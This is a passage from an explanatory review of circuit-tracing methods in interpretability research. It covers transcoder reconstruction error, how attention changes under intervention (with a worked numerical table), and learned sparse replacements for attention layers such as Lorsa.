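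Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original and local replacement models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over several layers, especially on the size of the effect. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, but with them the directions of the effects matched slightly less well and the errors in size were worse. The researchers suspect the frozen normalization scales are the cause, since only the original model can divide a larger vector by a larger number.

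Goodfire compared the method's results with a mechanism that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The cross-layer transcoder also has features that promote large numbers. However, the top feature promoted much the same years whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Goodfire suggests that scoring one feature in isolation may explain the discrepancy, since features work together in the full model. Goodfire also selected the features using only the prompt with 1711. This partial replication doesn't establish whether the transcoder divides the computation as the neurons do.

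Even a connection that is real on one prompt may not generalize to others. The part of an edge that bypasses attention is an activation times a fixed weight, so we can compute this weight for every pair of features. Many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Those weights probably have no effect on what the model does.

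### When the intervention recomputes attention

The experiments hold attention fixed, as the graph assumes, but attention is not fixed when the original model runs freely. The head in the earlier example has weights 0.9 and 0.1, values 2 and −1, and an output of 1.7. Suppose a single feature supplies both the first position's value and its entire advantage in match score.

| What the feature supplies | Edge | Effect of removal, attention frozen | Effect of removal, attention recomputed |
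|---|---|---|---|
| The value only | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| The score advantage only | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In the last row, removing the feature sets the first value to zero and evens out the weights, so the output falls to −0.5. With attention frozen, it falls only to −0.1. An experiment with frozen attention would confirm the edge in every row but would not show the difference. Such an experiment tests whether the graph describes how information moves along fixed routes. We have to let the attention patterns change to learn what happens when the feature is missing from the model.

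A similar problem may explain a gap in one of the published graphs. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think the word matters mainly because it changes where attention heads attend.

Researchers must also choose how to treat the other features. Ameisen and colleagues usually prevent knock-on effects within the range of layers they change. Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes features inside that range, which captures more of the consequences but repeatedly adds reconstruction error. Hanna and colleagues make iterative patching the default in their library and offer the other method as an option. The two methods can give different results for the same feature even when they treat attention identically.

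### Learned replacements for attention layers

Kamath and colleagues (see the section on attention) explained match scores through pairs of features but kept the original heads. A behaviour may be spread over several heads, and one head may take part in many behaviours. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the whole attention layer, much as a transcoder substitutes for an MLP. They call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention, and report that it finds cleaner and more specific versions of known head behaviours.

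They combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and traced an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the next token. The graph showed what the attention units moved and which pairs of features made them attend. They found little else of interest, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended the approach to a larger model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa units and transcoder features as nodes.

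Adding attention units makes more of the computation visible, but it also adds another approximation with its own reconstruction errors. Attention units need to be tested with interventions as much as transcoders do, and an intervention that tests why a unit attends to certain tokens must let its attention pattern change.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model itself to use fewer attention connections. On indirect-object prompts, many heads in the sparse version of GPT-2 are nearly inactive, and the circuit for choosing the name is far simpler. This training avoids the error terms of a substitute attention layer. But the simpler explanation applies to the altered network, and the original may solve the task in another way. The same limitation applies to the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues trained to work without LayerNorm.
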